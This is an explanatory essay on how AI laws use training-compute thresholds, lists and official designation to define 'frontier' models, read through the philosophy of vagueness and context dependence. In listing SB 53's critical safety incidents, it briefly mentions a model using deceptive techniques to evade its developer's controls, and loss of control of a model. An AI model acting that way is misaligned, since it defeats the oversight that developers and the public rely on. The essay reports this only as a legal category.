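# Compute thresholds as definitions of scope in AI regulation: how precise they are and what still depends on context

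## What is a compute threshold, and how can a law define a term?

A compute threshold is a cutoff for the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers use such cutoffs to decide which models a law covers. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, puts duties on the developers of "frontier" models. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is, roughly, one that can perform many different tasks.

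A company that releases a model above that threshold must publish a report on it and tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The European Union (EU) set a threshold of 10^25 operations in its AI Act. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used 10^26, until President Trump revoked the order on taking office. New York and Illinois have since drawn on California's law for similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

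### What the number counts

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. Training sets their values. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a process in which a computer runs through a large amount of data and adjusts the parameters step by step, so that the model learns. Each step requires arithmetic, mostly on floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use for fractions. One such operation is called a FLOP, and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute.

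SB 53 counts the total number of operations, however long they take. This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car travels.

Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an NVIDIA chip for AI work with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week (604,800 seconds), one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a single chip would need some 530,000 weeks to reach 10^26. A developer with about 10,000 chips could reach it in a year, or somewhat longer because chips in real training runs fall short of their rated speed. A developer with 530,000 could do it in a week, and a rule like California's would count the two runs the same.

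The exponents can also make two thresholds look closer than they are. The number 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros, which some papers write as 1e26) is ten times 10^25, or one order of magnitude larger. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train is at five times the European threshold but only half the Californian one.

### Why lawmakers count compute

Legislators worry about what a model can do and the harm that might follow. They use compute as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the one they care about.

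The case for this proxy starts from scaling laws, the patterns researchers have found in how a model's prediction error, or "loss", falls as compute, data and the number of parameters rise together. These patterns are steady enough that a developer can estimate the improvement before paying for an expensive training run, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Practical abilities improve less smoothly with compute than loss does. While OpenAI was developing its language model GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and then the scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites this as an ability that seems to appear suddenly with scale, but notes that some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring method.

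Training compute is a good proxy for capability among the best models, but a much weaker one lower down the field. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of capability, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80–90% of performance differences among the best models to compute. Across all 809, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and much of the rest was associated with the company that built the model or with features of the individual model. The two percentages come from different calculations, so the gap between them is not a meaningful figure, and the data end well before the current generation of models.

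Lawmakers also like compute for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. It is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. No one can test a model's capabilities at that stage, because the model does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler rely heavily on these advantages. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but defend it as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, with other evidence used to decide what to do about them.

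### Three ways to define a term

A law that regulates "frontier" models needs to define the term so that companies can tell whether the law applies to them. Most people in the field could name a few frontier models, but a law also has to settle which others count. When SB 53 was before the California Assembly, its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described frontier models in *SB 53* (2025) as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems, which could mean the top three models or the top thirty. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, leaving the term unclear leads some companies to comply unnecessarily, out of caution, and others to break the law without meaning to.

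In logic, the extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. At a wedding with a guest list, the extension of "guest" is the people on the list. A defining condition is the test a thing must pass to belong to the extension, such as "over 18" for entry to a bar. A list gives the extension directly, but with a condition someone has to work out what passes. The result can change while the condition stays the same, as when more people turn old enough to pass the "over 18" test every day.

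Legislators can define a term by listing what it covers, by setting a numerical condition, or by giving a description that someone has to interpret. AI laws use all three, sometimes in the same document.

Listing is the most direct. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
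- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

No other event counts, however alarming. But these are kinds of event, so someone still has to decide whether a given episode belongs to one of them, and the meaning of "materially" alone could be disputed. A list of names would leave less to decide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes something close to such a list. It names eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, among them OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, but offers them as examples and does not propose them as a legal definition.

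The 10^26 line is a numerical condition. Bommasani and colleagues describe this sort of threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies heavier scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. American law has many such rules. Banks with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. These rules are attractive because two officials with the same figure should reach the same answer, even if they disagree about whether a bank is dangerous.

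Executive Order 14110 is the best example of a description left to judgement. Its main definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered models that show, or that someone could easily modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. One example in the order was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want to make biological or chemical weapons. Someone has to decide, for each model, whether its performance is high enough and whether it lowers the barrier substantially. The order also defined the same term numerically, using the 10^26 line, to determine who had to report until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. The number was much easier for a company to apply, though the description was closer to what the government feared.

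A single definition can also mix the types. SB 53's compute threshold applies only to foundation models, which the statute defines by description. For example, a foundation model must be trained on "a broad data set", but the statute gives no figure for how broad.

### Vague words and relative words

A word like "frontier" has two possible problems that a number might fix, and people often confuse them.

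One is vagueness, and the standard example is "bald". According to Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, some people are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and some are borderline, because neither the concept nor the way people use the word fixes an exact number of hairs. More information does not settle a borderline case. Two people who disagree about how many hairs a man has can count them, but if they agree on the number and still cannot say whether he is bald, no further fact about his head will help. The entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases "inquiry resistant".

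Some philosophers disagree, holding that baldness begins at an exact number of hairs but that people cannot know what it is. Applying the word is about as hard either way, because a boundary that nobody can find doesn't help anyone enforce a law.

A number removes this kind of doubt by fixing the cutoff. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats "tall" as meaning "whose height exceeds t", where t is left open. "Taller than 173 cm" sets t to 173 cm. Similarly, California's drafters set t to 10^26 in "trained with more than t operations".

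They also had to choose compute as the thing to measure before they could pick a number. A term can be vague about which features matter as well as about where to draw the line. The encyclopedia's example is "intelligent", which leaves open which abilities count and how to weigh them against each other. "Frontier" is vague in the same way, because a model might belong at the frontier for its size, its skill at programming or the danger it poses, and a model that qualifies on one of these may not qualify on the others.

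The other candidate is context dependence. A term is context-dependent when what it applies to varies with who uses it, when, or for what purpose, even though the things themselves have not changed. For example, a man can be tall among accountants and short among professional basketball players, as the abstract of Shapiro (2006), *Vagueness in Context*, points out. His height is the same in both cases, but the comparison class, the group against which people judge him, is different. By contrast, a teenager comes to satisfy "over 18" by getting older, which is a change in her rather than in the context.

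"Tall" is vague as well as dependent on context, which is one reason the two properties are easy to confuse, but a term can have either one without the other. If everyone agrees to talk only about professional basketball players, the comparison class is fixed, yet some players will still be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall for the sport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that specifying the comparison class for "tall" does not remove the borderline cases. "The tallest person in the room" is precise, ties aside, because a tape measure can settle who it is. But it still depends on context, since it picks out a different person in a different room, and someone can stop being the tallest when a taller person walks in, even though their own height hasn't changed.

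Not every philosopher would separate vagueness from context dependence so sharply. Shapiro holds that what a vague word applies to shifts even within a conversation, and that in some cases a competent speaker can either apply the word or not without misusing it or getting the facts wrong. If he is right, context partly explains how vague words work. "The tallest person in the room" would still be an example of a phrase that depends on context without being vague.

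A threshold such as 10^26 can make a category precise, so that every model falls clearly inside or outside it, without making the category independent of who is applying it, when, or for what purpose. California's legislators seem to have expected that context would still matter. A provision quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page tells the department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, with the aim of covering models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That instruction uses "frontier" once as the statute defines it and once in its ordinary sense, and a yearly review would be pointless if the two senses could never come to cover different models.

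## Why do "large" and "frontier" cover different things at different times?

In ordinary use, the AI models that count as "large" or "frontier" change from year to year, even when the models themselves stay the same. "Large" means large relative to a standard, which depends on what people are comparing and why. "Frontier" means at the front of a group, so a model can stop being a frontier model when someone else builds a better one.

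### How "large" gets its standard

Linguists call words like "large" and "tall" gradable adjectives, because a thing can have more or less of the property they describe. *Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000) borrows an approach from the linguist Christopher Kennedy in which "tall" stands for a function that takes a person and returns their height. "John is taller than Mary" is then true when John's height is greater than Mary's, regardless of what height counts as tall.

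"John is tall" is harder, because it mentions only one height. Something outside the sentence has to supply the other. "Large" works the same way, and a simple way to write this is:

"x is large" is true when size(x) ≥ s

Here size(x) is the size of x, and s is a standard set by context, like the open value t in the earlier example of "tall". For training runs, size(x) can be training compute. Two people can agree that a run took 3 × 10^23 FLOP but disagree over whether it was large, because they have different values of s in mind.

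The standard for a word like "large" depends partly on the noun it modifies. Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), distinguishes adjectives like "red", which he calls predicative, from adjectives like "big", which he calls attributive. "This is a red book" splits into two claims, that the thing is a book and that it is red, but "this is a big flea" does not split into "this is a flea" and "this is big". If it did, we could conclude that a big flea is a big animal, since fleas are animals.

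He also points out that if one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know it is a red car. This would not work for a large training run, because someone who hears only that a thing is "large" learns almost nothing about its size until they know what kind of thing it is.

The inference about the flea is bad however we understand Geach's phrase "split up logically", and that is enough to show that "large" needs a noun. A later paper, *What Is an Attributive Adjective?*, objects that Geach never explains the phrase and leaves readers to work out its meaning from how he argues, which is a fair complaint about his general theory.

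But the noun often isn't specific enough to settle whether an adjective like "tall" applies. Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, relies mainly on the comparison class, which is often just the set of things people are talking about. Applying "tall" to a set sorts its members into those that are clearly tall, those that clearly aren't, and those the speaker can't decide about. The same object can be sorted differently in a different set.

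Klein imagines someone who sees two blocks and calls the bigger one tall. After several taller blocks are added, the person calls the same block short. Klein thinks the first answer was not a mistake. The block was tall in the pair and short in the larger group, and "tall" meant the same thing throughout.

Klein would reject the formula above as an account of what "tall" means. He argues that theories built on degrees of height are circular, because they explain "taller than" by comparing degrees and then use "taller than" to define a degree. He starts instead from plain "tall" and says that one thing is taller than another if, in some comparison class, the first counts as tall and the second does not. The word "an" is longer than "a", for example, because "an" is a long word among words of one or two letters.

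His objection is weaker for training compute, because an engineer can count the operations in one run without looking at any other. The disagreement matters little here, since the meaning of "large" on its own depends on context under either account.

### Four training runs

The table below compares four well-known models. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3, and the other three are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models. All four figures are rounded.

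| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Large for its year? | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | Yes | One billionth |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Yes | About 1/1,600 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | About 1/25 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | All of it |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described their image-recognition model, AlexNet, as one of the largest convolutional neural networks (a type of model suited to images) anyone had trained. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. A single A100, the chip from the earlier example, could perform the same number of operations in under half an hour at its rated speed.

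There is no official value of s for each year, so the values here are illustrative. If s is 10^17, all four runs count as large. At 10^23, AlexNet no longer counts, and at 10^26, only Grok 4 does. These results would hold even if the outside estimates were wrong by a factor of about two.

By the standards of 2025, AlexNet and GPT-3 were clearly small. Whether GPT-4 was small depends on whether we compare it with the biggest training runs or with all of them. It used about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Grok 4, but that was still more than most developers could afford. It is uncertain how Grok 4 compares with the training runs of 2026, because the developers of leading models rarely publish how much compute they used.

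A person who called GPT-3 large in 2020 was comparing it with the training runs of that year. Klein's discussion of blocks suggests why the bigger runs that came later didn't make that judgement false.

In another of Klein's examples, people are watching jockeys weigh in before a race, and someone says that Bill, one of the jockeys, is tall. This can be true even if Sam, a basketball player who isn't there, is much taller. But if someone mentions Sam, people tend to include him in the comparison, and Bill no longer seems tall. Klein draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who noticed that the boundaries of a comparison expand easily and are difficult to shrink again, but saw no reason to think the wider boundary was closer to the truth. Similarly, once someone has mentioned Grok 4, it takes some effort to think of GPT-3 as large, even in a conversation about 2020.

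The comparison class for "large" depends on the developer as well as the year. Training GPT-3 took more operations than one A100 could perform in 1,500 weeks at its rated speed. A university group that trained a model of that size in 2025 could reasonably have called the run large for a university, while a company with a hundred thousand newer chips could reasonably have called it small.

### What the comparison is for

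People who agree on the comparison class may still disagree about the standard, because they can have different norms in mind. Graff gives the example of two dogs, Fido, who is fourteen, and Rover, who is twenty. Someone might call either of them "old for a dog". They probably mean that Rover has lived far longer than dogs normally do, but they may mean only that Fido is past the age when dogs are healthiest.

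Graff proposes that "expensive" means "costs significantly more than is typical", and that "tall", "old" and similar words follow the same pattern. What counts as typical can vary, as it does with the dogs. It can also depend on what someone expected. Graff imagines telling a young nephew who has always been short for his age that he is "so tall", because he has grown more than she expected since she last saw him.

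Whether two things differ "significantly" depends partly on the size of the difference and partly on what we care about. Kennedy (2006), in *Vagueness, Context Dependence and Interest Relativity*, reduces the proposal to the claim that a thing is tall if it has a significant degree of height. Which degrees are significant, and so which things are tall, can change with the group under discussion or the speaker's interests.

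Two officials looking at the same list of training runs in 2025, with the same figures, could disagree about which runs are "large" and both be using the word correctly. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP might be too small to matter to an official planning the electricity supply for a region with many data centres, but large enough to worry one concerned about models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

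Interests also affect how small a difference people can ignore. Graff describes a child who watches her make coffee and points out that a few grains have fallen off the scoop. Graff doesn't replace them, because the two amounts are "the same for present purposes": telling them apart would cost more effort than it was worth. But she also imagines someone who wants to use coffee grounds to tip a finely calibrated balance. For that person a single grain could matter. (She uses cases like these in her account of the paradox of the heap, an old puzzle about words without sharp boundaries.)

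A legal threshold can make a small difference in compute important. An engineer would normally treat training runs of 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP as the same size, but once a law draws a line at 10^26, the company's lawyers have to treat them differently.

Not everyone accepts that interests belong in the meaning of these words. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises Graff's theory. He describes it as saying that a vague word keeps the same content while the truth of a statement can change with the time at which we evaluate it. This can seem odd because Mount Everest seems to be tall whether or not anyone cares about mountains, and it would be strange if it stopped being tall because people's interests had changed.

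One reply is that "tall" might be more like "famous" than it looks. A singer can stop being famous without changing at all, because fame depends on other people. On Graff's theory, Everest would similarly stay the same height and lose only its relation to a norm that people care about. This makes the result less strange, though it still conflicts with the feeling that tallness belongs to the mountain. The two sides disagree about what sort of property "tall" describes, but both can accept that a speaker's purpose often affects what they count as tall. That is enough to make a law's scope unclear if it uses "large" without defining it.

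### The rule can stay the same

The word "large" can cover different models from year to year without changing its meaning. The philosopher David Kaplan, in *Demonstratives* (1989), distinguished a word's "character", the constant rule for using it, from its "content", what the rule produces on a particular occasion. For example, the rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking, so it refers to different people even though all English speakers have learned the same rule.

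We can think of "large" as meaning roughly that a thing's size reaches the standard for the context. Someone who learned this meaning in 2012 could still use it in 2025, but they would need to learn a lot about newer training runs to apply it correctly.

"Large" is only partly like "I", because its comparison class can change within a sentence. Klein points out that words like "that" have to keep the same reference when we shorten a sentence. If I say "Jude drank some of that, and Leo did too", I can't mean that Jude drank whiskey and Leo drank orange squash, even if I point at both bottles. But in a furniture shop I can point to an armchair and then a sofa and say "This is comfortable, and that is too", meaning a comfortable chair and a comfortable sofa. Similarly, "AlexNet was large for its time, and so was Grok 4" is natural because each run is large by the standards of its own year.

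Philosophers also disagree about which part of the meaning changes. Some contextualists hold that a vague word has a different content in different contexts, as "I" does. Graff thinks this happens much less often than one might expect. On her view, "tall" can express the same property each time, but whether someone has that property can depend on more than their height. On both views, the same words can cover a training run on one occasion and exclude it on another.

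### Why "frontier" is different

Graff's theory fits adjectives better than nouns. "Tall" comes with a scale, which is why we can form "taller". A noun like "heap" has no scale built into its meaning, and Graff says that extending her proposal to nouns would require a separate analysis for each one. Kennedy also finds it unclear how the theory would apply beyond gradable words. "Frontier" is a noun that people in AI use to modify other nouns, and it has no comparative form, so we need to analyze its meaning separately.

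A frontier model is at or near the top of some set of models, usually all those that exist at the time, so whether a model counts as frontier depends on the other models in the set. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other model had a higher published estimate of training compute. Two years later, Grok 4's estimate was about 25 times as high, which left GPT-4 far below the maximum even though its own training compute had not changed.

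If "large" is judged against every training run since 2012, a hundred runs can all be large, and one more big run won't much affect whether the others qualify. "Frontier" can be less stable, because a single new run far ahead of all the others can push every earlier run out of the category.

The word "near" is also vague. A model with 90% of the leader's compute is near the maximum, and one with a millionth of it is not. It's less clear whether a model with a fifth of it is near, and exact compute figures for every model wouldn't settle the question.

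If "frontier" refers to capability, it also has the same problem as "intelligent", because people can weigh abilities differently. Klein calls such adjectives nonlinear because they don't always let us rank two things. If Sue is better than Dick with numbers and Dick is better with people, there may be no definite answer to who is cleverer. For the same reason, there might not be a single most capable model for the others to be near.

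Any two training runs can be ranked by the number of operations they used, which is an advantage of compute as a measure even before lawmakers choose a threshold. But lawmakers must still decide how close to the largest run another must be to count as "frontier", and which runs to include in the comparison.

### Four kinds of definition

Since a term can be vague, context-dependent, both or neither, there are four kinds of definition:

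| | Same result in every context | Result depends on context |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | "more than 10^26 operations" | "the largest run to date" |
| **Vague** | "large by the standards of 2020" | "frontier" |

If we agree on how to count operations and accept the published estimates, Grok 4 meets the definition "more than 10^26 operations" and GPT-4 does not, regardless of who applies it or when. More models will meet the definition as companies train new ones, but the models that already meet it will continue to do so.

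The phrase "the largest run to date" is precise, but a different run can satisfy it each year. As with "I" in Kaplan's account, the rule for "to date" stays the same while what it refers to depends on context, in this case the time of use. If a law contained the phrase, a court might have to decide whether it meant the date the law passed or the date someone applied it. If companies kept their runs secret, the public might not know which was the largest, but that would not make the phrase vague, because the companies' records could settle the matter.

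"Large by the standards of 2020" has the opposite problem. Naming the year fixes the comparison class, so GPT-3 still qualifies today and AlexNet still doesn't. But consider a run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-3's compute. It was well short of the biggest runs of 2020 and far beyond what most developers were doing. Whether it was large by the standards of that year is unclear now, and it will be just as unclear in 2040. (Strictly, the phrase should name a purpose as well as a year, for the reasons Graff gives.)

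"Frontier" is both vague and context-dependent, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. If a legislature wrote "at the frontier as of March 2023", later models would no longer move the boundary, but officials could still disagree about whether a model with a fifth of GPT-4's compute was "near the maximum".

Suppose a legislature defines a frontier model as one trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. If GPT-4 was the largest run in March 2023, the cutoff then was 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25, counted as frontier. If Grok 4 was the largest when it came out in 2025, the cutoff rose to 5 × 10^25 and GPT-4 no longer counted. Anyone with the compute figures could apply this definition, but they would get a different answer for GPT-4 in 2025 than in 2023.

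The legislature could make both changes at once and write "at least a tenth of GPT-4's compute", which is 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the published estimate. This definition would be precise, and whether it covered a given model would never change. It would also cover every later model above that figure, however far behind the leading models it was.

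## Can the category be fixed by listing its members?

A legislature that wanted to avoid arguments about what "frontier" means could leave the word out and list the models the law covers by name. A developer would then check the list to find out whether the law applied to a model.

Readers of a list don't need to supply a standard or a comparison class, so an electricity planner and a weapons expert would get the same answer about which models it covers, whether in 2025 or in 2040. The legislature would not need a single measure as a proxy either, because it could add one model for its compute and another for its skill at finding software flaws. Drug laws already work partly this way, by naming the substances they control. An AI law could use as its list the eight models that the California report on frontier policy named in March 2025.

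### What a list leaves out

A law covering only those eight models would not have applied to Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The US Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on both from 12 to 30 June 2026 (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The drafters of a 2025 list could not have named them because Anthropic had not yet released them.

To cover new models, a list needs either an official who can add names or a rule for deciding which unlisted models also count. The names alone don't determine that rule, because many rules can fit the same names.

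Suppose a rival company trains a model called X with 10^27 operations, after the four models in the earlier table (AlexNet, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4).

| Definition | Covers before X | Covers after X |
|---|---|---|
| "Grok 4" | Grok 4 | Grok 4 |
| "more than 10^26 operations" | Grok 4 | Grok 4 and X |
| "the largest run to date" | Grok 4 | X |

Before X, all three definitions cover the same models. Three officials could each use a different one, agree about every model, and discover only when X came out that they had meant different things. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar point with "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may apply to the same animals but differ in meaning.

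### "These, and anything relevantly like them"

The legislature could treat the eight names as examples and extend the law to any model "relevantly like them". In chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrates teaching by example with a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has seen a clear case, but he doesn't know how much of it to copy, such as whether he must use the same hand or put his hat under his seat.

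A developer comparing a new model with the eight listed would face similar questions. DeepSeek let anyone download the parameters of R1, for example, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept those of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet private. A new model might match o3 at programming and be much worse at everything else. The law's purpose determines whether that model is "relevantly" like the examples.

American drug law has a clause of this kind. A 1986 act extends some controls to chemicals with a structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado refused to apply the act to a drug called AET, after chemists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough.

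A general rule helps because the boy can learn from "take off your hat in church" which part of the example matters. But Hart argues that general rules also leave some cases unclear. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars and buses, but it is less clear whether it covers an electric toy car. The people who wrote the ban could not foresee every case, and they had not fully decided what they wanted, since they had never weighed a quiet park against a child's fun with a toy.

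Hart calls this feature of rules "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In *Verifiability* (1945), Waismann distinguishes it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already waver over how to use it. "Gold" might not be vague in practice, but if a substance passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, we would have to decide whether to call it gold. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remove vagueness, but no rules could cover every unexpected case like this.

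For example, the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The EU adopted it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, on the grounds that it can answer users' queries, including by searching the web. ChatGPT's reported user numbers met the threshold, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*, but they could not settle whether a chatbot was a search engine.

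Compute thresholds have open texture too, because they contain words as well as a number. A developer can average the parameters of several finished models to make a new one, with almost no further training. We can't tell from the figure 10^26 whether the new model was "trained with" all the operations used to train the old ones.

Hart did not think lawmakers should try to settle everything in advance. A rule that leaves no room for judgement will also apply to cases they never imagined, sometimes with bad results.

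### A sample needs a rule for comparison

A law can make "relevantly like" much clearer by specifying one sample and how to compare other things with it. From 1889 to 1960, the metre was defined this way, as the distance between two marks on a metal bar kept near Paris.

Ludwig Wittgenstein claimed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that we can say neither that the standard metre bar in Paris is one metre long nor that it isn't, because of its special role in measuring. Saul Kripke disagreed in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), asking why the bar isn't a metre long if it is 39.37 inches long. On his account, someone can use the bar's length at a particular moment to fix what "one metre" refers to, and the term still refers to that length if the bar later shrinks. If "one metre" meant whatever length the bar had when the term was used, everyone's height in metres would increase when the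 bar shrank.

The bar also had to be measured under specified conditions. Metal expands as it warms, so the definition used the bar's length at the melting point of ice. A 1927 revision added the air pressure and the position of the supports.

In SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, California tried to define AI models by comparison with a sample. The version the state Senate passed that May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes it, the bill also covered any model whose training compute was large enough that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024".

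The performance clause was meant to keep the law from becoming obsolete as developers found ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every year. A model that performed as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024 would need 5 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. Both models would be below the fixed threshold, but the performance clause would cover them.

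The words "in 2024" matter for the same reason that the particular moment matters in Kripke's account. Without them, someone applying the clause in 2026 might compare a new model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations to a 10^26-operation model from 2026. The 10^26-operation model would have benefited from the same improvements in training, so the new model would probably fall short of it.

The drafters seem to have had trouble with the year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a performance clause without a year. A footnote adds that "in 2024" had been left in the bill's definition by mistake and that the bill's author had agreed to remove it. By May, the performance clause included "in 2024".

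The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", without giving a date for the comparison. It calls this a "moving relative benchmark", which is right only if "today" means the day someone applies the definition, not the day the think tank published it.

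Even though it included a year, the May clause was much less exact than the definition of the metre. It named no particular model as its sample, and in May 2024 no developer had announced a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models trained with the same compute can also differ in performance, and the clause didn't specify whether a new model had to match the best, a typical or the worst of the 2024 models.

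Although the year fixed which models to compare with, the tests could still change, because the clause relied on benchmarks (standard tests) "commonly used" for state-of-the-art models. Researchers tend to replace a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right, and nobody may have run the 2024 models on its replacement.

The legislature could have named one model, one test and a minimum score. That would have been much more precise, but it would have made the law depend on a single test, and developers could have trained their models to do well or badly on it.

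According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics instead feared that a clause about similar performance would eventually bring in smaller models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replaced the clause with a requirement that the training compute also cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that this change worked in the opposite direction. The performance clause added models below the compute threshold, while the cost requirement could exclude models above it.

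### Letting an official decide

A law can also give someone the job of naming models as they appear. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act also presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations belong to this category.

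This is a "relevantly like" clause, but the Act specifies who applies it and what they should consider. *Legal Considerations* lists seven criteria from an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel now has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

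Article 52 of the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The list only partly defines the category, because a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to it even if the Commission hasn't listed that model. A developer therefore can't assume that an unlisted model is exempt.

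If the Commission designates a model, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months if there are new reasons, or challenge the decision in the EU's courts. There is little experience with enforcement so far. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received its questions about safety, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

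The United States has chosen a more secretive system. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the category of "covered frontier model" but gives no compute figure. It directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model should receive the label.

Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

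The order gives the director of the National Security Agency the power to make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model meets it. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, takes it to cover decisions about particular models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) holds that the director does both, and objects that nobody outside checks the result.

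A secret threshold is different from a vague one. The classified test could be exact, and two officials with the same benchmark results might always agree. On one view, baldness has an exact cutoff that nobody can find. The classified threshold would be similar, except that some people know where it is and can tell a developer which side of it a model is on.

This arrangement has advantages. It tests for the ability the government is worried about rather than relying on compute as a proxy. A developer that asks about a particular model can get a definite answer. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, strongly criticizes the order but acknowledges that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

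Developers lose advance notice, because a company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts but cannot predict how the model will do against a threshold it isn't allowed to see. Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats similar models alike. In October 2026 the government still had not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know. The NSA's deputy director had also declined to tell reporters which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

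Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually review. The comparison is a weaker criticism of the scheme if it is really voluntary, because a company that dislikes the process can stay out.

The Center for American Progress argues that it is voluntary "in name only". It points out that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the order, and that OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, but seeing what happened to Anthropic would have given OpenAI a reason to cooperate.

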